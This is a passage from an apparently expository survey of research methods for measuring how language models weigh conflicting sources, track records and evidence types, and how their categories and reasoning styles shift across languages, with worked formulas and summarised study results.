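| 4 | Elder: December | Weather service: November |

Across the four versions, each source gives each month twice and comes first twice. A model that always chose December, or always chose the last report, would agree with each source in two versions. Only a model that responds to the source would agree with the weather service in all four.

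To test which kinds of evidence a model accepts, the researcher keeps the source the same and changes what supports the claim, for example from a trial on forty fields to the memory of one harvest. Changing only the evidence is harder than changing only the source, because a description of a trial tends to be longer and contain more numbers, and the model may respond to those differences rather than to the trial.

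### Turning choices into weights

A logistic choice model turns the recorded choices into numbers:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(x_A − x_B))).

P(A) is the probability that the model accepts claim A. x_A and x_B list the features of the two claims, such as 1 if a weather service made the claim and 0 if it didn't. β lists a weight for each feature. The formula multiplies the difference in each feature by that feature's weight and adds up the results.

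Suppose the weather service makes claim A, the elder makes claim B, and the feature "comes from a weather service" has a weight of 0.8. The feature is 1 for claim A and 0 for claim B, a difference of 1, so the model accepts the service's claim with probability P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69. If the elder's claim has a feature with a weight of 0.5 that the service's claim lacks, such as a dated list of observations, the total falls to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the probability to about 0.57.

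The weights describe an epistemic framework more fully than a list of accepted sources does, because they show how much each source affects a model's choices. Two models might both select "tradition" and "science" on a questionnaire, but if the weight on the weather service is 0.1 in one model and 3 in the other, the first chooses the service 52 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. The weights also show what would change a model's choice. If each extra correct forecast in a source's record has a weight of 0.2, the two choices in the first example would be equally likely if the elder had four more correct forecasts than the service.

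These weights are in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which researchers also use for single claims. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models the results of earlier experiments one at a time and defines each result's weight as the change it makes in the log-odds of a hypothesis.

The formula can mislead in several ways. A single weight for elders is inaccurate if the model gives their claims more weight on planting than on infections, or the reverse. A strong tendency to choose the first report also hides the effect of the source. If position has a weight of 3 and the source has a weight of 0.8, the model accepts the service's claim 98 percent of the time when it comes first and 10 percent when it comes second. The 54 percent average would suggest a source weight of only 0.16, so the researcher should give position its own weight. If the model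 accepts the service's claim every time, the best-fitting source weight is infinite. The researcher then needs to test cases where the elder has better evidence.

### Early work on convincing text

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models answer questions when real web pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to collect paragraphs on both sides. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered each question after reading one paragraph from each side, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

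The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing. Adding a first line to say that the text was about the question made the paragraph substantially more convincing. These models responded more to apparent relevance than to signs of credibility that matter to people.

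The finding is limited evidence of how models judge sources. Wan and colleagues deliberately left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge a source only from the paragraph itself. Adding references also changes how a text looks without necessarily improving its evidence. The models tested are several generations old.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, changed the source and kept everything else the same. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each model saw two tables that differed in only one entry, such as a woman's date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were invented, the model could not know the answer from its training.

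The sources were also invented. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with common American names. For each pair of tables, the researchers measured

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources),

where P(A) is the model's probability of choosing the answer in table A. If a model gives one date a probability of 52 percent without sources and 60 percent when a government agency supports it against a newspaper, SP is 8 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the date itself. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

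All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one marked as having none. When both claims had sources, the models overall preferred governments, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. No model had circular preferences, such as preferring a newspaper to an individual, an individual to a social media user, and a social media user to the newspaper.

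Some of these preferences are small. Gemma 3 4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points, equivalent to a weight of about 0.14 if the choice was otherwise even. The preference for government may also come partly from expertise, because the researchers invented agencies to suit the subject. For example, a person's date of birth came from a civil registry, whose job is to keep such records. A ministry contradicting a resident about what happened on the resident's street would be a different test. Schuster and colleagues accept that the ranking of sources could change with the topic and the source's expertise.

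#### Popularity and demographics

All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether the models were only responding to larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

A source's demographic characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, women, older people and newspapers from the same place as the subject. In studies, human readers have tended to find men more credible, so the models did not simply reproduce that prejudice. For these models, a test that varied only sources' gender or age would have missed the larger differences between institutions and individuals.

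#### Repetition

Repeating a claim could reverse the order. When two identical tables from the same social media user contradicted one table from a government agency, every model preferred the user's version. The repetition moved the models' preferences by an average of 30 points, although it added no evidence. One table from each of two different users had a similar effect (34 points). When the researchers listed both users above a single table, the effect fell to 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of users who supported the claim. A conflict-pair experiment should state each claim the same number of times.

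#### Stated and actual preferences

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. They compared these answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts in 195 cases, one for each combination of 13 models and 15 contrasts between sources. In 139 cases, the direct answers favoured the same type of source as the choices, but significantly more strongly. In 38 cases, a significant preference reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but older people when asked directly.

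Other experiments also found gaps between models' stated judgments and their choices. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between the paragraphs that models rated as convincing and the ones whose answers they adopted when paragraphs conflicted. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models identical content attributed to different news outlets, journals or shops. The match between the models' choices and their direct rankings of the sources varied widely by model and kind of source. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor substitute for testing which ones it follows when they conflict.

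However, models' choices depend on the options offered. When Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models gave it an average probability of 12 percent or less, but three Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B gave it between 40 and 56 percent. Declining to choose was reasonable because the tables gave no way to settle the question. The preferences between sources were weaker with this option but persisted, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

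### Track records, independence and timing

The models that Schuster and colleagues tested had to guess how reliable each source was. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gives models that information and removes the influence of prestige by using anonymous observers, labelled O1 and O2, as sources. A source's identity therefore matters only for working out who observed what and how often that observer has been right.

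The benchmark has 500 invented situations, 300 of which form a tightly matched core. In one of them, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of the first observer's last eight reports and four of the second's. The researchers then exchange the two records and leave everything else unchanged. The effect of the record is

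Δ = P(B | O2 has the better record) − P(B | O1 has the better record),

where B is the answer that O2 supports. In a separate conversation, they ask the model which observer has the better record, to check that it can work this out.

They vary four other features in the same way:

- evidence quality, meaning whether a photograph, log, document or recording fully identifies the object or only part of the identifier is available;
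- independence, meaning whether two reports come from separate observations or from one observation that both pass on;
- event time, meaning whether a report describes 12:00 or 08:00, when a trusted record already gives the situation at 10:00;
- text order, meaning which report comes first in the prompt.

The table shows results for seven of the 13 models on the core situations. The second column gives the share of correct answers about which record is better, and the columns after it give effects in percentage points. A negative effect of text order means the model favours the report that comes last.

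| Model | Identifies better record | Record | Quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
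| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All seven models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but the effect of the record on their choices ranged from 0 to 100 points. Some of that range is compatible with good reasoning. If one observer is right seven times in eight and the other is right half the time, the second observer's report provides no evidence, so the first observer's claim has an 87.5 percent probability of being true if nothing else separates the reports. A model that chose claims in proportion to their probability would show an effect of 87.5 − 12.5 = 75 points, close to Grok 4.3's result. A model that always chose the likelier claim would show an effect of 100 points, as GPT-6 Sol did. Neither method would produce an effect of zero.

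When asked where a binder was, Qwen3.5-27B responded far more to which report came last than to which observer was usually right, even though the order of the reports had no bearing on the binder's location. With a trusted record that settled the question, all seven models were right at least 96 percent of the time, so a test with clear answers would have hidden these differences.

The results for independence show why one weight may not describe a model in every situation. Independence had an effect of 0.7 points on GPT-6 Sol in a design that also varied the observers' records. The records had an effect of 94.3 points and decided nearly every choice, so other factors could have little effect. In another test, two speakers either passed on the same observation or reported separate ones, and independence had an effect of 42.3 points on the same model.

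Small changes to the prompt can also alter the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models with text added just before the question. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the record from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the facts as a list of records made no further difference, but adding a general rule to consider reliability, quality, independence and timing raised the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. Even irrelevant added text reduced the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Estimated weights therefore describe how a model behaves with a particular kind of prompt, and researchers should repeat the test with several kinds.

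### Tradition, scripture, experience and trials

Experiments about binders and dates of birth can't distinguish Tendai, who consults elders and a diviner about drought, from Rudo, who reads a rain gauge. Making that distinction would require an experiment that presents conflicting claims from oral tradition, scripture, personal experience and controlled trials on the same question. Few experiments come close to this, and almost none include oral tradition or scripture.

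*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) includes a comparison between evidence from controlled experiments and evidence from a witness who observed the answer without an experiment. But the questions come from school science and trivia datasets, and the models already knew many of the answers. A preference for experimental evidence on these questions may not extend to questions a model can't answer from memory.

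*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about spiritual sources. Guan adapted an experiment in which people in 24 countries rated meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan gave the same task to six models, with and without a description of a real participant to imitate. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the spiritual leader was rated more credible, and in the other two the ratings were almost equal.

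When Guan rewrote the statements with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", ten of the twelve combinations favoured the physicist, although the new statements were just as empty. The models seem to have matched speakers to vocabulary instead of trusting scientists in general. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that this can happen but not how widespread it is.

A second experiment by Guan tested standards of explanation with a scenario in which a trusted expert who shares a belief admits that how it works is "a mystery". After this admission, people's confidence fell by an average of 0.61 points for a religious belief and 1.13 for a scientific one. When the models imitated the same people, their confidence in religious beliefs hardly changed (between −0.25 and +0.09), while their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points. The models started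 with roughly the same confidence as the people, so a questionnaire about beliefs would not have revealed this difference in how they responded to evidence.

### Source bias and justified trust

One objection to these experiments is that preferring a reliable source is good judgment. If weather services predict rain better than strangers on social media do, a model that sides with the service is using evidence, and calling this a bias would penalise the model for being right.

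Many of the preferences models show for particular sources are reasonable. Khan, Amani and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when it appeared with health papers but only 19 percent when it appeared with papers on computer vision. That is sensible, because the journal's expertise is in medicine. Other preferences had no such justification. Models often treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date, even though both contain the same information.

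Models do not reliably favour more accurate sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a different number, and measured how far the model's answer moved. Across nearly 670,000 trials with 132 outlets, the models moved further for more reliable outlets at a rate close to chance. An outlet's popularity affected the answers about twice as much as its reliability did, though neither effect was large. Newer and larger models did no better. The reliability scores combine several published ratings of news sites, so the result depends on those ratings being right.

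To separate the two explanations, a researcher can include both the kind of source and its reliability in the choice model:

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = β_s (s_A − s_B) + β_r (r_A − r_B).

Here s records the kind of source, and r = ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of the source's reports that are correct. β_r measures justified trust and β_s measures source bias. If the claims are the only two possibilities and the sources make independent errors, someone who accepts each claim in proportion to its probability has β_s = 0 and β_r = 1. For example, if one source is right 90 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, the log odds in favor of the first source's claim are ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3, or odds of 3 to 1.

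To estimate β_s, the researcher states the same track record for each source. If the elder and the weather service have both been right in 18 of the last 20 seasons, the reliability term is zero, and a model without source bias should side with each half the time.

A short record doesn't quite settle which source to believe, because a sensible reader also has earlier expectations. Suppose those expectations carry the same weight as ten past forecasts, nine correct for the service and five correct for the elder. After 18 correct forecasts out of 20 from each, the reader's accuracy estimates are 27/30 = 90 percent for the service and 23/30 ≈ 77 percent for the elder. If the two then disagree, the reader would still give the service about a 73 percent chance of being right. With 180 correct out of 200 from each, that chance falls to 55 percent. The stated record must therefore be long enough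 to outweigh reasonable expectations, or the prompt must state each source's long-run accuracy.

The researcher also has to vary the track records to check that the model uses them. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Qwen and a Gemma model hints about multiple-choice questions and told them how accurate the source was. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased the hint's weight by 5.89 in log-odds. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. If a model largely ignores track records, a preference between sources with equal records may still come from its assumptions about their reliability. Testing with equal records is more informative for a model like Grok 4.3 or GPT-6 Sol, whose choices follow the records closely.

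#### What happens when models see the records

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a track record removes preferences based on identity. A participant draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour. The model then estimates how reliable the report is. The researchers changed only the description of the participant. In the most extreme of ten model configurations, the model treated the report as worthless 46 percent of the time when the participant was Black and 9 percent when the participant was White. It usually justified this by claiming to be impartial. When the models did assess a report, they rated Black participants as slightly more reliable, so an analysis that excluded refusals would have missed the problem. Conflict-pair experiments should likewise count refusals as results.

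The models then went through twelve rounds, learning after each one whether the report had been true. When Black and White participants had identical records, the gap in the models' trust in them fell below 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale in four of the five configurations tested. Evidence of reliability can therefore remove most of an identity effect, though the experiment didn't include different ways of knowing.

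Guan's third experiment tested whether a source's track record affects how models rate the explanations it supports. In an invented village, two people forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each model then rated explanations of other events from 0 to 100, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. In five of the six models, natural explanations scored 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster supported them than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

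The models gave spiritual explanations ratings close to zero when nobody supported them, so the worse forecaster's support had little room to lower them. Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a lifelong resident of a village where people believe spirits exist. This raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap remained in four of the five models that had shown it and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. But the remaining gap isn't necessarily a bias, because a good record of forecasting river levels may be little evidence that someone is right about ghosts.

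Another result is harder to explain by relevance alone. Guan kept the record of 18 correct forecasts and changed only how the forecaster accounted for it. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, all six models gave the record less weight in judging natural explanations, by roughly 5 to 18 points. Some of this may be caution about methods that nobody can check. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen, crediting an "intuitive sense" of the river reduced trust at least as much as crediting the spirit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the spirit reduced trust more than intuition did, which suggests that the spiritual content itself had an effect. The clearest test for source bias would be the next river forecast, where the record is directly relevant and the forecaster's explanation should matter least.

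Track records only help with claims that later events can settle. An elder's or a diviner's rain forecasts can be checked against the weather, but believers and non-believers would not agree on how to score a scripture's explanation of why people suffer. An experiment can still measure how much weight a model gives to scripture on such a question, but whether that weight is too high or too low depends on the baseline and on whether epistemic frameworks can be ranked.

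## Testing a model's categories and reasoning style across languages

A conflict-pair experiment gives the model competing claims. In ordinary use nobody supplies them, so the answer depends on the model's ontology, meaning what it treats as existing and how it categorizes things. Tendai and Rudo already differ in their ontologies, since one classes the drought as a punishment and the other classes it as weather.

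### Trees, humans and simulated people

*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) examines ontological assumptions in chatbots and in software built on them. In its opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked for a picture of a tree, drew a lone trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Adding "I'm from Iran" to the request, or writing it in Persian, still produced a tree standing alone. Roots appeared when the prompt began with "everything in the world is connected". Counting the countries represented in the pictures would have captured any Iranian decoration, but not whether the tree had roots.

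Missing roots are weak evidence about a model's assumptions, though, because roots are underground and most photographs of trees leave them out. The paper describes a hypothetical class whose art teacher always draws trees with roots. One child draws roots after hearing the teacher's stories about how everything is connected, and another copies them from a friend, so similar drawings can have different meanings.

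Haghighi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions, once each. When asked "What is a human?", GPT-4 and Bard gave biological and cultural definitions, and Bard added a social one. The researchers consider this variety shallow because the definitions all started from a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when explicitly asked for non-Western views, and no chatbot used that idea when answering the other questions. The chatbots also listed individualist, humanist and rationalist traditions one by one, rarely labelling them Western, but often grouped non-Western traditions under broad headings such as "African ontologies".

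The paper then examines the design of Generative Agents, a program in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. The program selects which memories a character recalls by scoring them for relevance, recency and importance. Its developers expected a breakup to score high on importance and breakfast to score low. The program records only waking events, so dreams can never influence what a character does, although many traditions treat dreams as important. A user can change a character's surroundings, for example by setting the stove on fire, but the program never rewrites the paragraph that describes who the character is.

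Reading a system's design shows where an assumption enters it, which testing its outputs can't do. But leaving out dreams may just keep the program simple. Haghighi and colleagues did not build a version with dreams and compare the characters' behaviour, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Turning the probe into a score

Haghighi and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative probe, not an exhaustive evaluation. They developed the questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, and at least two researchers interpreted the answers. Several questions are about the chatbot's own ontology, so the answers to them are self-reports. Bard, for example, described its ontology as fluid and said it adjusts to new data, although a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

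To turn the probe into a measurement, a researcher would first choose one distinction, such as whether an answer treats a person as a separate individual or as part of a web of relations. The test would use perhaps 50 everyday requests about grief, inheritance or illness that never mention ontology, each repeated many times. Two coders who don't know which model wrote an answer would label it, and the researcher would report their agreement. The researcher would then repeat the requests with an explicit instruction to consider people as interconnected, and calculate

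G = p_asked − p_default,

where each p is the share of answers that use the relational view. If the share is 5 percent by default and 90 percent on request, G is 85 points, so the model can produce the view but rarely does so unasked. If the share only rises from 5 to 10 percent, the model may be unable to use the view at all. The four chatbots seemed to belong to the first case, but one answer per question is too few to estimate either share.

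### The triad task

Cultural psychologists distinguish two styles of thinking. An analytic style concentrates on separate objects and the categories and rules that apply to them, while a holistic style gives more attention to context and relationships. The triad task is a short test of this difference:

1. The researcher names three items, such as a kettle, a saucepan and tea, and asks which two go together most closely.
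2. An answer of "kettle and saucepan" counts as categorical, because both are cookware. "Kettle and tea" counts as relational, because people use a kettle to make tea. The remaining pair counts as neither.
3. The researcher repeats the question in all six orders of the items, each time in a new conversation, and then does the same with many other triads.
4. The relational share is R = relational answers / (relational + categorical answers).

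Twenty triads in six orders, with five repetitions of each order, give 600 answers. If 240 are relational, 330 categorical and 30 neither, R = 240 / (240 + 330) ≈ 0.42.

The precision of this number depends mainly on the number of triads. Suppose R varies from triad to triad with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 triads, the standard error of the average is about 0.3 / √20 ≈ 0.07. With four, it would be 0.15, even if the researcher repeated each triad a thousand times.

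A model could also pair the kettle with the saucepan because both stand on the stove, which is a relationship. The researcher should therefore ask for reasons in a separate set of runs. A model could pair "kettle" with "tea" by word association alone, since the two words often occur close together in text. Triads in which both pairs occur together about equally often would reduce that problem.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of such tasks on a language model. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT with people around the world. For attitudes, they treated the model as one more country in the World Values Survey, according to IT Brief Australia. They also gave it psychological tasks, including triads. They found that its performance on cognitive tasks most resembled that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.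 The resemblance declined with distance from those populations (r = −0.70), and distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = 0.49).

That result describes a model from 2023. A more recent comparison of American and Chinese models, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), did not find a simple Western pattern. It used eight tasks, four of them on cognitive style, and the results often reversed the human pattern. On two of the four cognitive-style tasks, the American models scored higher on holistic markers than the Chinese ones. One of these was image generation, where OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored higher than the Chinese model iRAG-1.0.

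### The same model in Chinese and English

Models from different countries differ in training text, size and post-training, so a difference in their responses has many possible explanations. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang instead compared each model's responses in English and Chinese. Their study, *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), the researchers gave each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs.

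Four tasks measured social orientation, or how far a respondent puts the group before the individual. In three of them the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". In the other, they chose between pairs of circles with more or less overlap to represent a person's closeness to family or colleagues. Three further tasks measured thinking style:

- In an attribution task, the models read about someone's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it.
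- In a reasoning task, they judged arguments that are valid but have implausible conclusions. If everything made of plants is healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, it follows that cigarettes are healthy.
- In a prediction task, they estimated how likely things were to change, for example whether two kindergarteners who fight might become lovers as adults.

Both models gave more group-oriented answers in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, they also put more weight on circumstances, rejected more of the valid but implausible arguments and predicted more change. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT recommended an insurance slogan about "your future" when prompted in English and one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese.

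#### How large the differences are

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation s within the groups:

d = (M_Chinese − M_English) / s.

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These correspond to correlations of about 0.24 and 0.37, using r = d / √(d² + 4).

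These conventions come from research on people, where s measures how much individuals differ. When one model answers 100 times, s measures only how much its answers vary from run to run. That variation is often very small, so a small shift can produce a large d.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* illustrates this with an experiment on mental health. When ChatGPT-4o read a message from a friend, its average rating for recommending a therapist was 81.20 in English and 72.27 in Chinese. The standard deviations were 4.23 and 7.58, so d ≈ 8.93 / 6.14 ≈ 1.45, far above the threshold for a large effect. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 20, the same difference would give a d of 0.45. Studies of language effects should therefore report the raw difference and, where possible, divide it by the human standard deviation.

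### Retesting with newer models

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the findings of Lu, Song and Zhang depend on the particular models and tasks. They object that the original study had only four to twelve items per task. Repeating the same items can't make up for having so few, as the calculation with triads shows. The original items had not been released, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5, on 30 to 60 items per experiment. A supplementary experiment repeated the task with circles.

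| Task | Chinese compared with English in Lu, Song and Zhang | Language effect in Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | More group-oriented | None overall; significant in DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Attribution | More weight on circumstances | None overall; significant in ERNIE, GPT and Qwen |
| Arguments | More rejection of valid but implausible conclusions | None in any model |
| Prediction | More change expected | None overall; significant in GPT and Kimi |
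| Circles | More overlap | ERNIE only |

The retest makes it doubtful that language has a consistent cultural effect on every model. But it isn't an exact replication, and two of its results have little bearing on the original claim. In the attribution experiment, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so they would also expect little difference here. The retest of reasoning used arguments that agreed or conflicted with collectivist values, so it didn't test whether a model accepts that cigarettes are healthy.

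Sun and Wang also required a reason for every answer and set the temperature to zero, and either change could have affected the results. In their four main experiments, language had a significant effect in seven of the 32 combinations of model and task, while chance alone would produce one or two at the 5 percent level. Language therefore seems to affect some models on some tasks, but not to move them reliably towards one style of thinking.

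### A Western framework in fluent Indonesian

The anthropologist Gareth Barkin argues nearly the opposite of what Lu, Song and Zhang claim. In an essay republished by Asia Times, Barkin argues that models keep a Western worldview when they switch languages, and calls this "epistemological persistence". The essay summarises research that Barkin published in the International Review of Modern Sociology. The University of Puget Sound gives the paper's title as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*.

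Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about education, responsibility and wellbeing in English and Indonesian, and about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate. The models' answers about *pendidikan*, or education, focused on individual development, critical thinking and jobs, and largely left out the ethical discipline that scholars of Indonesian education emphasise.

The most informative test concerned *malu*, which dictionaries translate as shame. Anthropologists describe it as something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among others, which a person may feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as a private emotion when a scenario merely used the word. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Lack of information about the word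 doesn't explain this advice, since the models could define it correctly.

The Asia Times essay gives examples as evidence but doesn't state how many scenarios Barkin used, how many times the models answered each one or how the answers were coded. It compares the models' answers mostly with scholarship, including work by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, and some Indonesians today may disagree with that scholarship. Some might also want help with a painful feeling they describe to a chatbot. A stronger test would give the same scenarios to Indonesian speakers and have coders compare their advice with the models' without knowing which was which.

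The journalist Kelsey Piper found a similar result for values. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), Piper paid translators to put 15 questions from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked three models each question three times per language. The answers were mostly alike across languages. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's.

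Piper also shows how easily a cultural explanation can fit random variation. When asked which qualities children should have, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, so a Chinese emphasis on manners doesn't readily explain ChatGPT's answer. When asked about attending a protest, DeepSeek advised against it in Chinese but not in English. ChatGPT's advice didn't change, so the difference seems to come from DeepSeek rather than from the Chinese language.

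### How an answer can both shift and persist

The two claims are compatible because they compare different things. Lu, Song and Zhang compared a model's answers in one language with its answers in another. Barkin compared a model's answers in Indonesian with Indonesian ways of thinking. Suppose Americans make relational choices in 35 percent of triads and Chinese people in 75 percent, while a model does so 30 percent of the time in English and 45 percent in Chinese. Then

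shift = 45 − 30 = 15 points,

remaining gap = 75 − 45 = 30 points.

The model's answers have moved in the expected direction but are still more like the Americans'. A study that reports only the shift or only the remaining gap can miss the other.

A model's answers also depend on whether a prompt names a culture or merely uses its language. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often give English-centred answers in other languages, but give more local ones when the prompt describes the cultural context. They call this difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. It matches Barkin's results for *malu*, where a direct question brought out the social meaning and a scenario didn't. It also fits Lu, Song and Zhang's finding that telling a model, in English, that it was an average person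 born and living in China shifted its answers towards the Chinese pattern.

Language and culture can shift a model's answers in opposite directions. The mental health experiment in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* varied both the language of the friend's message and where the friend lived. ChatGPT-4o's depression ratings were 1.5 points lower when the message was in Chinese, but 2.3 points higher when the friend was a native Chinese speaker living in China. An experiment that always paired Chinese text with a Chinese setting could not have separated these effects.

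Some researchers suggest that persistence occurs because models work in English internally. *Do language models think in English* describes a study of models' internal processing that found they seem to go through English when responding in other languages. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its reasoning in English before answering in another language. But reasoning in English doesn't require Western assumptions, as the English prompts with a Chinese persona show. The amount of training text may also matter. Lu, Song and Zhang chose English and Chinese partly because models have plenty of training text in both, while Indonesian, which Barkin used, probably had a much smaller share.

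A developer's country may also have an influence, but the evidence conflicts. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models put harmony first. Sun and Wang, however, found no significant difference between Chinese and Western models in any of their four main experiments.

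An experiment could separate these influences by combining each prompt language with each setting, and with no setting at all. It would test models from several countries on both definitions and scenarios, and compare their answers with those of people who speak each language. The prompts without a setting could follow the example of *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues. Its 2,156 questions in 12 languages concern things that vary by place, such as laws and measurements, but never name the place, so each answer shows which one the model assumed.

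### Translation, published items and national averages

A difference in a model's answers between languages may come from the translation of a single word. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* tested whether seven models rated humans and AI differently on qualities such as creativity. In English, the models rated humans higher on emotional perceptiveness, but in Chinese the difference was close to zero. Back-translation (translating the Chinese back into English) showed that the Chinese phrase meant consideration for others rather than sensitivity to emotions. "Productivity" had also shifted in meaning. No other quality had, and these two were the only ones on which the models distinguished humans from AI in English but not in Chinese.

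Grammar can affect the results even when a translation is accurate. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorted image captions into analytic ones, which focus on the main object, and holistic ones, which attend to the context. Professional translation of human-written English captions into Japanese changed the classification ratio by an average of 13.21 percent, even though the same people had described the pictures. Subject matter had a larger effect. GPT-4o's Japanese captions were holistic 73 percent of the time for images from Japanese culture, 47 percentage points more than for a standard set of photographs.

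Back-translation won't catch every problem, because two languages may lack words with the same meaning. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreements between languages that come purely from such differences. If the nearest word for "valid" in one language also means "reasonable", a model could reject the argument about cigarettes in that language without reasoning less formally. One safeguard is to have two translators work independently, then compare how much the model's answers differ between languages with how much they differ between the two translations.

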